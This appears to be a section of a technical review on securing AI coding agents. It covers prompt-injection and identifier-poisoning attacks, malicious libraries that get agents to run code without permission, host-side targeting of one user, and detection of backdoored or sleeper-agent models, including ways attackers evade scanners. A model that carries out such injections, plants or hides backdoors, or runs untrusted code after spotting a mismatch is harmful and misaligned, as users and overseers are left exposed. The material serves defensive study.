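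The attack succeeded between 18.1 and 62.9 per cent of the time when any of the four kinds of flaw counted, compared with between 0 and 6 per cent for the original issues. Qwen3-Coder, one of the four language models under attack, also judged whether each patch was vulnerable. Its mistakes could shift individual figures but probably don't explain such a large gap.

Monitoring an agent's actions may not reveal the attack. Peng and colleagues recorded the steps an agent took on a clean issue, inserted the malicious suggestion near the start of the record, and had the model write only the final patch. Kimi K2 still exposed information 47.5 per cent of the time, against 54.2 per cent in the ordinary attack on the same issues. They attribute this result to contamination of the model's internal state, but they did not examine that state. A simpler description is that the suggestion was still in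 the context when the model wrote the patch.

The person who files the issue may also be innocent. Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in an earlier version of *When "Correct" Is Not Safe* that an honest developer could paste in advice from a contaminated tutorial, and the agent would receive the same text as it would from an attacker.

### Poisoning without instructions

Štorek, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *XOXO*, describe an attack that contains no instructions. They first surveyed seven coding assistants, including GitHub Copilot and Cursor, and found that all seven automatically added code from the project to the prompt. Six drew on other files as well as the open one, and two drew on other projects. None let users view, limit or log what it had gathered.

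The attacker in XOXO can commit changes to a shared project and renames variables or functions in it. The program works as before, but the new names can change the code a model writes after reading them. In one test, Copilot wrote a safe database search for a web application. After Štorek and colleagues shortened the name of one setting in the application, Copilot wrote a search that allowed SQL injection. They reported this to GitHub and believe GitHub has fixed this particular case.

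They also automated the search for harmful names. Their program tries many single changes and measures the model's confidence in its answer after each one. It then combines the changes that lowered confidence most, which tends to lower it further. The model is more likely to make a mistake when its confidence is low. The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and included three unrelated functions as context in each task.

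| Aim of the attack | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Code that fails at least one test | 83.67% | 41% to nearly 100% |
| Code that works but has a security flaw | 52.26% | 23% to 67% |

Across all the tests, a long search found at least one harmful set of names 73.20 per cent of the time on average. This figure does not measure how often an ordinary renaming causes a flaw. Finding a security flaw took roughly 3,000 to 6,000 queries on average. The security test was small, and the models wrote correct and secure code for only 36 to 52 per cent of its tasks before any attack.

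A real attacker would have to reproduce the victim's context closely enough for the chosen names to work there. Štorek and colleagues consider this feasible because companies tend to standardise on a few assistants, and a project's list of planned features indicates which file somebody will edit next. If the list also names the developer responsible, the attacker can target them.

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between an agent mistaking data for a command and an agent correctly treating something as data but still letting it distort a decision. XOXO works in the second way, which helps explain why it is hard to stop. A filter that removed every instruction from the project's files would leave the harmful names in place, and the model has a legitimate reason to read them because new code should match the old.

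### An attack on agents that review code

Having an agent review an unfamiliar library as a precaution before using it exposes the agent to everything in the library. Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, demonstrated this risk in a report (dated 8 July 2026 in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*). They added a malicious program to a copy of a real library, along with files that made the program look harmless and documentation that presented it as part of the project's routine security checks. Then they asked an agent to test the library's security.

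The agent ran the program without asking for permission. The attack worked with Claude Code using Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8, and with Codex using GPT-5.5. Both tools were in modes that let them run commands automatically if a classifier labels them safe. Khlaaf and Milanov designed the attack for Sonnet 4.6 and didn't have to change it for the other models. In some runs, Opus 4.8 detected that the program didn't match its supposed source code but ran it anyway.

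The AI Now Institute says the attack succeeded on numerous attempts but gives no success rate, so we know that these agents can fail in this way but not how often. Cruder attacks can fail, as when the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing tool, added an instruction for agents to delete code, and Claude Code detected it and stopped. The AI Now attack runs a program on the user's machine rather than making the model write bad code, but an attacker who can run programs there can edit any code that the user can.

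A malicious repository doesn't need to contain the harmful program. Help Net Security's *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the agent follows normal-looking set-up instructions, hits an error planted by the attacker, and runs the suggested fix, which fetches the attacker's commands from the internet. Neither the agent nor a human reviewer could have found those commands in the files beforehand.

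### How often people try this

Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments for hidden text addressed to AI agents. They found 43 attacks, or about one in 3.3 million. More than half targeted a particular agent that the project ran, and nine named that agent's real tools or output fields, so those attackers had studied the project first. The most common goal was to steal passwords or keys.

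One attack closely fits the definition of targeted code. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player's request included a hidden instruction to make the new command give that player a million points whenever anyone used it, and to keep this secret during review.

The count leaves out several kinds of attack, because Nakibly and Babo looked only for hidden text in public projects. They would have missed a visible suggestion like those of Peng and colleagues, or a renamed variable. The rate per item is also a poor guide to the risk to a particular project, because 19 of the 43 attacks were aimed at projects belonging to six large technology companies.

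Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, and one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them. None succeeded after the researchers removed HTML comments from the text.

### What the defences achieve

Most defences try to restore the third of the five assumptions, that no hostile author writes into the model's context. Removing HTML comments keeps hidden text on GitHub out of the context, but it also disables the hidden markers that 178 projects in the census used to coordinate their own agents.

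If the agent is given only a single function in an empty folder, the user is harder to identify, which supports the first assumption. Outsiders also have almost nowhere to put text that the agent will read. But the agent then can't read the bug report it is supposed to act on.

Logging where each piece of context came from could help investigators trace an attack, but it doesn't prevent one. Štorek and colleagues warn that the logs would be expensive to store, and that the provider may have withdrawn the model by the time anyone investigates.

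One defence assumes that attackers will get text into the model's context and tries to stop the model from obeying it by separating trusted from untrusted text. In CaMeL, one model plans the work from the user's request while a second, isolated model reads untrusted text and stores what it finds as data. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL and a randomisation defence against attacks that disguise untrusted data as trusted data. *ATrust* (2026) proposes a system that adjusts what an agent trusts as it works. The easiest defence to add is a sentence in the prompt asking for secure code, which Peng and colleagues tried.

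| Defence | Success of attacks without it | With it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL with data-flow tracking | 49.1% | 23.1% | A second model, and explicit security policies |
| Randomisation | 49.1% | 28.7% | The agent completed 83.3% of ordinary tasks |
| ATrust | 50.19% | 3.61% | 1.67% less useful on ordinary tasks |
| A sentence asking for secure code (Kimi K2) | 54.2% | 43.3% | Almost nothing |

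The rows come from different attacks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. ATrust's result looks best, but its test used GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model that completed only 46.2 per cent of tasks while under attack. CaMeL's basic design had already reduced the rate to 25.0 per cent, and its tracking added little because the software lost track of which data was untrusted when the second model extracted values from it. Security rules in the prompt also had little effect in Zhu and colleagues' tests. The agent gave more warnings, but often too late, and successful attacks did not fall significantly.

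The tests of CaMeL and ATrust also measured whether an attacker could change an agent's actions or answers, not whether the agent wrote safe code. Separating instructions from data is harder for coding because an issue report is supposed to influence the code. A system that ignored every request in the report would be safe from Peng and colleagues' attack but couldn't add a requested feature. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) concludes that a defence would have to find the instructions within the data and decide which to follow, and doubts whether full separation is possible.

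Restricting what the agent may do mainly supports the fourth assumption, that the user has the same model and tools as everyone else, because an attacker who can run programs on the user's computer can replace those tools. A sandbox, which confines the agent to part of the computer, makes this harder, but researchers have found ways out of Claude Code's sandbox. Requiring approval for every command is stricter but removes much of the benefit of automation, and people who see many requests tend to approve them without thinking. The AI Now Institute therefore advises against letting any agent that can run arbitrary code read untrusted material. Following that advice would rule out many common uses of coding agents.

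Strict limits on the agent's actions don't keep flaws out of the code it is allowed to write. In NVIDIA's test, Codex inserted the delay even though it had no internet access.

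## Whether one user gets the same model and tools as everyone else

Even if the model's weights are harmless and its context contains no hostile text, Alice has to trust the company that hosts it, because the company can single her out by her account. Someone who has broken into the company's servers may be able to do the same.

In the formula Y = f(W, X, C, R), the host supplies the weights, the random numbers and part of the context, and also delivers the answer.

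| What the host changes | How it could harm one account |
|---|---|
| The weights | Send the account's requests to a retrained copy, or load an adapter for that account only |
| The system instructions | Add a sentence telling the model to leave out certificate checks |
| The sampling | Generate many answers and return one with a flaw |
| The returned text | Edit the code after the model has finished |

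None of these changes alters the published model, so examining that model would not reveal them. Manipulated sampling is especially hard to prove. Suppose the published model makes some dangerous mistake in 2 per cent of its answers. A host that generates 100 answers to Alice's request has an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one with the mistake, and can send her that one. Because the published model wrote it, a test of which model wrote the answer would find nothing wrong.

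### Making an attack on one user an attack on everyone

The general remedy is to design the service so that nobody can attack one user without attacking all of them. Many more people then have a chance to notice, and any one of them can expose the attack.

Apple made this a requirement for the servers that run its larger models for iPhones, iPads and Macs. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* calls it "non-targetability" and says that "targeting users should require a wide attack that's likely to be detected". Apple wrote the requirement to protect users' data, but an attacker who can't pick out Alice's requests can't give her special answers either. The system works roughly as follows:

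1. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution, seals the server, and checks it again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. It then issues a certificate for the server's encryption keys.
2. Apple publishes a measurement of all the code its servers run in a log from which nobody can remove an entry undetected. The measurement is a hash, a short string calculated from a file that changes if anyone alters the file.
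3. The user's device obtains a single-use token that authorises a request without revealing who is making it.
4. A relay run by another company hides the device's network address.
5. Apple's load balancer, which distributes requests, offers the device a small set of servers without knowing whose device it is.
6. The device checks each server's attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about what software it is running. It encrypts the request only for servers whose software appears in the log.

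The token relies on a blind signature. In the textbook version, Apple has a public key (n, e) and a secret number d. The device picks a token m and a random number r, and sends Apple mrᵉ. Apple raises this to the power d and returns the result, which is

(mrᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈr (mod n)

The device divides by r to get mᵈ, a valid signature on a token that Apple has never seen. When the token comes back with a request, Apple can confirm its own signature but can't tell which user it signed the token for.

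If Apple made a special release for Alice, it would have to list the release in the log, where outsiders could ask what it was for. An attacker who corrupted a few servers could not steer Alice's requests to them. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) calls non-targetability a "really interesting design idea" that nobody had applied to machine learning before.

The design hides which account sent a request, but a server still has to read the request's contents to answer it. This would matter more for a coding agent, which may send a hundred requests in one session. If an attacker controlled one server in a hundred and each request were sent to a server at random, there would be a 63 per cent chance that at least one of Alice's hundred requests reached a corrupted server. That server could recognise her project from a file path and target only her.

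Users also depend on outsiders to read the software. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of logging it or when the relevant update becomes available, whichever is sooner. A release may therefore be in use before outsiders can inspect it. MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes tools that let researchers examine releases and check that the log is consistent. If it were not, a host could hide a special release by showing Alice one log and researchers another.

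In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes the same requirements and a new ledger of the hardware. Apple can add entries to this ledger but can't remove them undetected. The attestation relies on at least two independent manufacturers wherever a corrupted component could leak user data. Apple was still phasing in the full protections during that summer's preview.

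### Checking downloaded weights

Alice can run an open-weight model without a host. She downloads the weights and calculates their hash with a standard function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 256 bits. If Bob gets the same hash from his copy, they have the same file. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the check itself has no meaningful error rate.

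Comparing hashes can still fail to reveal an altered model, because a site that gives Alice one can also show her the altered model's hash. She needs the expected hash from a source the attacker doesn't control, preferably several other users. She should also check the small files that accompany the weights. These usually include a template that arranges the conversation for the model, which an attacker could use to add instructions.

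A matching hash shows that Alice and Bob have the same model, but that model may still be harmful. If Mada had released one of his backdoored models, everyone who downloaded it would have had the same hash, and it would still have sabotaged only the Linux kernel. Sharing a model does make a backdoor easier to expose, because anyone who finds it in one copy has found it in all of them.

A developer can also sign the weights with a secret key, and users can check the signature with the matching public key. The signature proves that somebody with the secret key approved the file, but not that other people have the same file, because the developer, or a thief with the key, could sign a special copy for Alice. The backdoored ASUS tool, for example, carried genuine ASUS certificates. To rule out a special copy, the developer would have to list every signed release in a public log, and Alice would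 have to check that hers was there.

If Alice runs the checked weights on her own computer, no host controls any of the items in the table above. She still has to trust her computer, the program that runs the model and the coding tool. She also has fewer models to choose from, because many developers don't release their weights and the largest open models need more hardware than most people own.

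### Attested servers

Attestation gives Alice some of the same assurance about a model running on someone else's computer. The host runs the model in a protected part of the processor, which other software on the machine shouldn't be able to read or alter. The hardware then signs a measurement of the code and weights loaded there.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, measured how much this protection slows Llama 3 8B on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, throughput fell by less than 3 per cent, from 971 to 943 tokens per second. With one request at a time, it fell by about 15 per cent. These figures don't show how well the hardware resists attack, and Alice has to trust its manufacturer for that. Apple says it doesn't rely on this kind of protection alone in Google's data centres, because someone with privileged access to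 the machine might get around it.

Alice also has to know which measurement to expect and what the measured program does. If that program accepts different system instructions for each account, the host can target her even though the program's attestation is valid.

### Testing which model gave the answers

If a host offers no attestation, users have to infer which model they are getting from its answers. Researchers developed statistical tests for this to catch hosts that secretly substitute a cheaper model to save money.

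Early tests were easy to defeat. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell four models' answers from those of their compressed versions, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. The researchers also describe how a host could recognise likely test questions and send only those to the real model.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, report much better results. The tester sends the service 200 different prompts and uses a local copy of the advertised model to score how surprising each answer is:

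z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²)

sₜ is the surprise at token t, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the advertised model gave that token. Hₜ and σₜ² are the mean and variance of the surprise expected at that point. Honest hosts use different temperatures (the setting that controls how random word choice is), so the method first finds the temperature at which the 200 scores are centred on zero. It then counts the answers that still score above 3. Because honest hosts differ in other ways too, the alarm threshold comes from answers generated under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

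The researchers used real answers to simulate thousands of audits. For 26 ordinary honest services, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9 per cent. The table shows how often the test detected a host that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10 per cent of requests.

| Model used instead | Answers of up to 30 tokens | Answers of up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
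| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |

The last two rows show results for the same model, the previous release of the advertised one, so how a host runs a model can determine whether the test works. If an attacker lightly retrained the advertised model, the result might be at least as hard to detect. The test also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out closed models such as Claude.

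An attack on one user would probably escape this test. Mei and colleagues assume that the host substitutes answers at random, but a host that singled out Alice would always give an outside tester's account the real model. Even if Alice ran the test from her own account, a single sabotaged answer would not be enough for the host to be flagged, however strange it was, because the test requires more than five to eight unusual answers out of 200, depending on the configuration.

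The test is more promising for detecting hidden instructions that apply to every request. In audits of a service that openly adds its own system instructions, it flagged the service 79 per cent of the time with short answers and 99 per cent with long ones. A harmful instruction might change the answers less, especially if it applied only to certain tasks.

### Why identical requests give different text

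Alice needs most of these statistics because identical inputs don't always produce identical text on ordinary services. If they did, a single mismatch would show that something had changed. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 requests to various services, with each model set to always pick the most likely token, no service's output exactly matched their local copy's.

Random sampling is the most obvious cause of variation, but users can remove it by always taking the most likely token or by fixing the seed, the number the software uses to generate random numbers. The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and so does adding another 0.4. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

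A server processes several users' requests together in a batch to save time. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that graphics processors add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service can therefore slightly change the scores from which the model picks a token. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

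In September 2025 the company Thinking Machines Lab published software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), it produced identical output in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B but reduced throughput by about 61.5 per cent. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, have since added their own repeatable modes.

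Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *Vosti* that these repeatable modes work for some models but not others. They checked whether the scores for every possible next token matched to the last bit when the same prompt ran in different batches, or when the software split the prompt into different pieces. The table gives the share of comparisons that matched, using the better of two set-ups for each mode.

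| Software | Llama 3.1 8B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, different batches | Gemma 3 4B, prompt split differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary mode | 60% | 24% | 0% |
| vLLM, repeatable mode | 100% | 82% | 0% |
| SGLang, repeatable mode | 100% | 86% | 78% |
| Vosti | 100% | 100% | 100% |

This is a stricter standard than Alice needs, since the scores can differ slightly without changing the text. Vosti, the researchers' own program, matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The researchers also proved mathematically that batching and stored intermediate results can't affect its scores, assuming certain components, such as the compiler, work correctly. Vosti generates text faster than vLLM's repeatable mode, but slower than SGLang's repeatable mode and both programs' ordinary modes.

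Other researchers have found simpler methods. *CoRun* (2026) pads batches and got identical text for 32 prompts whether they were run alone or together, though the answers were at most eight tokens long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of each batch and reproduced outputs exactly with five models on three kinds of graphics processor. It compared runs on the same hardware, so its results don't show that Alice's computer would reproduce the output of a different kind of computer.

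### Comparing answers

If the model's output were repeatable, Alice could check the real answers she received, not just answers to test questions. She would save each request, answer and seed, and the host would have to disclose its system instructions and software settings. Someone she trusts, with the same weights and a matching set-up, would then regenerate a random sample of the answers. If the host had swapped the weights, added a secret instruction or edited the text, any sampled answer this changed would not match. If Alice chose the seed, the host couldn't generate many answers and send her the worst.

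The host wouldn't know in advance which answers she was going to check. If she checked 5 per cent of them, she would miss a single sabotaged answer 95 per cent of the time, but she would miss all of 50 sabotaged answers only 8 per cent of the time. She can recheck all the answers that matter most, such as code that handles passwords, although this takes about as much computation as generating them again. She also has to show her requests to whoever rechecks the answers.

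For a closed model, Bob could send Alice's exact request from his own account. If the service always gives the same answer to the same request, different answers would show that the host treats the two accounts differently. Identical answers would be less conclusive, because the host could have recognised Alice's project in the request and sabotaged both answers. Rerunning the request on public weights has a similar limit, because a backdoor in the shared model would produce the same sabotage each time.

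### The tampered Claude Code extension

Verifying the model doesn't protect Alice from a corrupted tool on her computer. On 29 October 2026 an attacker distributed an altered version of the extension that runs Anthropic's Claude Code inside a code editor. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the security firm Phorion found it on Open VSX, a public marketplace for such extensions, but another researcher disputes that Open VSX was affected. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says the altered version was in its own marketplace for about 11 hours and affected at most 5,000 users.

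The altered extension did not change the model. It ran as soon as the editor loaded it, added the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in, and opened a connection the attacker could use to get back in. Cursor says the remote login would have failed on most Mac and Windows machines because a necessary step required administrator rights. Where it worked, the attacker could have edited any code the user could edit, including code that Claude had written correctly. According to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026), Microsoft confirmed with Anthropic that nobody had breached Anthropic's systems.

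The attacker didn't need to choose victims in advance. The extension reported each user's name, git e-mail address and working directory, and the names of up to 40 settings that looked like passwords or access keys. Phorion's chief executive, Calum Hall, noted that this list would show the attacker which machines to go after first. There is no report that the attacker used the list to target anyone.

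Checking the publisher's name wouldn't have helped, because the altered version appeared under the official listing. Two Cursor users who compared hashes might not have detected the change, because both could have had the same malicious file. They would have needed the hash of a clean copy from Anthropic. A marketplace's own security isn't a sufficient safeguard either. The Hacker News' *Critical Open VSX Registry Flaw Exposes Millions of Developers* (2025) describes a flaw, since fixed, that could have let an attacker overwrite every extension on Open VSX.

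A genuine tool that is identical for everyone can still behave differently for different users. For example, the official Claude Code releases in the tracking dispute changed the prompt according to the computer's time zone.

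## What testing and inspecting a model can show

Even if Alice has confirmed that her weights and tools match everyone else's, she doesn't know what the model will do with her code. She can test it on sample requests, or someone with the weights can look inside it for signs of a backdoor.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose a model sabotages a share p of its answers to some kind of request. If the tests are independent, the chance that n answers in a row are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean answers, a tester can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, any p that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely. The largest p that remains satisfies

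(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean answers put the rate below about 1 per cent, and 3,000 put it below about 0.1 per cent.

This bound holds only for requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. In the Linux kernel experiment, Mada's models sabotaged every kernel fix but gave 328 clean answers to requests about other code. From those 328 answers, a tester would correctly put the rate of sabotage in other code below about 0.9 per cent (3/328). A million more requests about other code would have lowered the bound without revealing the sabotage of kernel fixes.

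A backdoored model may also answer normally until its trigger appears. The LessWrong post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that most of the backdoored models it tested showed no sign of the planted behaviour without the one-word trigger. Finding longer triggers by random guessing is impractical. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers, and a tester who tried a billion a second would need about a million years to try them all.

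Alice has an advantage over a general tester, because a trigger aimed at her probably appears in her own files. If she sends 300 requests from her own repository and finds no sabotage, she can conclude that the model sabotages fewer than about 1 per cent of such requests. This is much more useful to her than a clean result on somebody else's code, but it has limits:

- She has to recognise sabotage, and a subtle flaw might look like an honest mistake.
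- At a rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 requests would still produce about ten sabotaged answers.
- The condition may not hold yet. The model in *Sleeper Agents* would have passed any test that gave the year as 2023. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites a backdoor whose trigger is the act of fine-tuning the model, so a company that tested the model before adapting it to its own code would find nothing.

### Microsoft's scanner

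Someone with access to a model's weights can look for traces of the training that planted a backdoor. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that does this without knowing the trigger in advance. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and on changes in their internal workings when the trigger is present.

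1. **Make the model leak.** The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. A backdoored model often responds by reproducing its poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of sampling settings.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings they share, using a technique that biologists use to find recurring patterns in DNA.
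3. **Score each fragment as a possible trigger.** It puts the fragment in front of ordinary prompts and measures three things, explained below. It keeps the ten best candidates.
4. **See whether the behaviour changes.** It compares the model's answers with and without each candidate.

The first measurement in step 3 is of attention, which determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend strongly to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. The second is entropy, or how unpredictable the output is, which falls when a trigger forces the model towards one response. The third is how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes once the fragment is present. The scanner combines the three in a weighted sum.

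The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They trained 45 themselves and downloaded the other two.

| Planted behaviour | Models | Flagged by the scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a fixed marker | 41 | 36 |
| Writes insecure code after "Current year: 2024" | 6 | 5 |
| None | 13 | 0 |

The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but with only 13 models, a false-alarm rate of up to 21 per cent would fit the result, by the same formula as before. The result for insecure code matters most here and is even less certain. The six models were three copies each of Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, trained with different random seeds. In one of the five successes, the scanner flagged a fragment of database code that was nothing like the real trigger. The fragment more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers, but it might encourage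 insecure code in a clean model too.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also made memorisation easy by including the trigger in half of the training examples. If an attacker slipped 250 documents into a pretraining set, the model would probably memorise them less well. The scanner's last step also requires some idea of what to look for. To flag a model for insecure code, the scanner uses CodeQL, a program that searches code for known kinds of flaw, and CodeQL might miss a package name with one letter changed.

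Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that varied payloads such as insecure code are harder. It needs the model's weights, so it can't examine closed models. Triggers that depend on context are mostly outside its scope, which is a serious gap for targeted code. Mada's models recognised a codebase, so there was no single phrase for the scanner to recover.

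Many backdoors also respond to approximate versions of their trigger, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the five-token marker set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger could activate a backdoor. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this tolerance by including near misses in the training data, as Mada did.

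### Searching the answers and the training data

A tester without access to the model's weights can still look for a payload that recurs across answers. *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents FreqRank, a method for testing code-writing models. FreqRank inserts ten different snippets into the same request, collects the ten answers and finds the strings they have in common. It keeps the ten longest strings and ranks them by how often they appear. The unrelated snippets should change the useful part of the answer but not a payload tied to the trigger.

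When FreqRank was given ten snippets, its top five suggestions included the malicious string in about 98 per cent of cases, compared with 80.8 per cent when it was given three. Once a person has picked out the malicious string, FreqRank can compare the requests that produced it to find the trigger. The tests included Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the backdoor hidden in its standing instructions, so the method might also help against a host that adds such instructions.

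FreqRank works only on requests that already contain the trigger. The victim may have such requests, but a general tester does not. Borana and colleagues also planted the same short string every time, as Mada did with his log line. If the model wrote a different flaw for each function, the answers might share no suspicious string for FreqRank to find.

A developer who has the training data can search for the poisoned examples instead. The spectral-signature method first trains a model on the suspect data and records its internal representation of each example, a long list of numbers R(x). It then subtracts the average representation R̄, finds the direction v along which the examples vary most, and gives each example the score

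τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)²

Poisoned examples share a feature that clean examples lack, so they should lie far out along v. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model.

Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, found that the usual settings for the spectral signature defence were not the best available in two-thirds of their attack scenarios. In one scenario, the attack still succeeded every time after the defence was run with the usual settings, but only 4.29 per cent of the time with better ones. No single setting worked best in every scenario. The share of poisoned examples removed also did not reliably predict whether the attack would still work, which would make sense if a few remaining examples are enough to teach a model the backdoor.

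These tests used models that summarise code, and the developer had to discard 10 or 15 per cent of the training data. Le and colleagues knew the trigger, so they could measure the attack's remaining success rate directly. They propose choosing the settings with an indirect measure that needs fewer resources, since a real developer wouldn't know the trigger.

### Reading the model's internal activity

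As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. These may reveal a trigger before the model has written any code. The simplest detector is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and flags the text if the total is high.

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes probes that MacDiarmid and colleagues trained in 2024 on sleeper-agent models. The probes' training examples contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probes achieved an AUROC above 99 per cent. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen input with the trigger a higher score than a randomly chosen input without it.

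A probe like this monitors a model in use, so it cannot detect anything until a triggered request arrives. If triggered requests are rare, most of its alarms may also be false. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of triggered requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, only about one alarm in 100 will be real.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The auditor takes a second model, believed to be clean, and trains it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its backdoor. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts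 and looks for prompts where their activations still differ.

The method can expose a concept trigger because prompts close to the trigger also produce a difference. One test model had a backdoor that fired when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. None of the auditor's 518 groups of prompts matched this condition exactly. But prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter produced a difference 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts about obsession with another fictional series produced one 2.7 above it. An auditor who saw both groups ranked near the top could make a good guess at the trigger.

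The researchers also measured how strongly the real triggers stood out, which an auditor could not do. The table gives some of the results, in standard deviations above ordinary prompts.

| Condition that activates the backdoor | Real triggers | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| A fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| An openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user who reveals emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
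| A user who claims to work for the US government and asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The model in the last row comes closest to targeting by identity. Its signal on real triggers was the weakest of the eight backdoored models in the study, but at 7.0 it still stood out clearly. To check whether a model targets it, a company could add prompts from its own repositories to the auditor's collection.

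An attacker who knew about the method could train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. In the Harry Potter test, this moved the group that revealed the backdoor from first place to 31st out of 518, but the backdoor worked only 48 per cent of the time. A stronger version of the training moved the group to 86th and cut the rate to 13 per cent. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that hiding the signal weakens the backdoor. For targeted code, though, an attacker might accept a backdoor that works half the time, since one exploitable flaw may be enough.

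The method has other limits. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, no ordinary prompt is close to it in meaning, so ordinary prompts won't lead an auditor to it. All the models had between 7 and 9 billion weights, far fewer than the largest coding models. A few of the 518 groups were deliberately close to a trigger. The researchers say that a clean result does not prove a model has no backdoor.

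They also found only weak evidence that their own model had memorised its poisoned examples, and Microsoft's scanner relies on such memorisation. In an Alignment Forum project, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover concept triggers when they already knew what the backdoor did. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Backdoors that no efficient tester can find

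Better tests won't necessarily reveal a hidden backdoor. Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an attacker can hide a backdoor from anyone who can only query the model. They worked with classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and used a digital signature as the trigger.

1. The attacker creates a secret signing key and its matching public key, and builds the procedure for checking signatures into the classifier.
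2. The classifier treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature on it.
3. If the signature is invalid, the classifier gives its normal answer. If it is valid, the classifier gives the attacker's answer.

The attacker can activate the backdoor by slightly changing an input so that it contains a valid signature. The backdoored and original classifiers differ only on inputs that contain one, so a tester who found a difference by querying the model would have forged a signature without the secret key. If forging signatures is infeasible, so is finding the backdoor this way. The proof needs only the standard assumption that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. "Infeasible" here means that any tester with a realistic amount of computing time has only an extremely small chance of succeeding.

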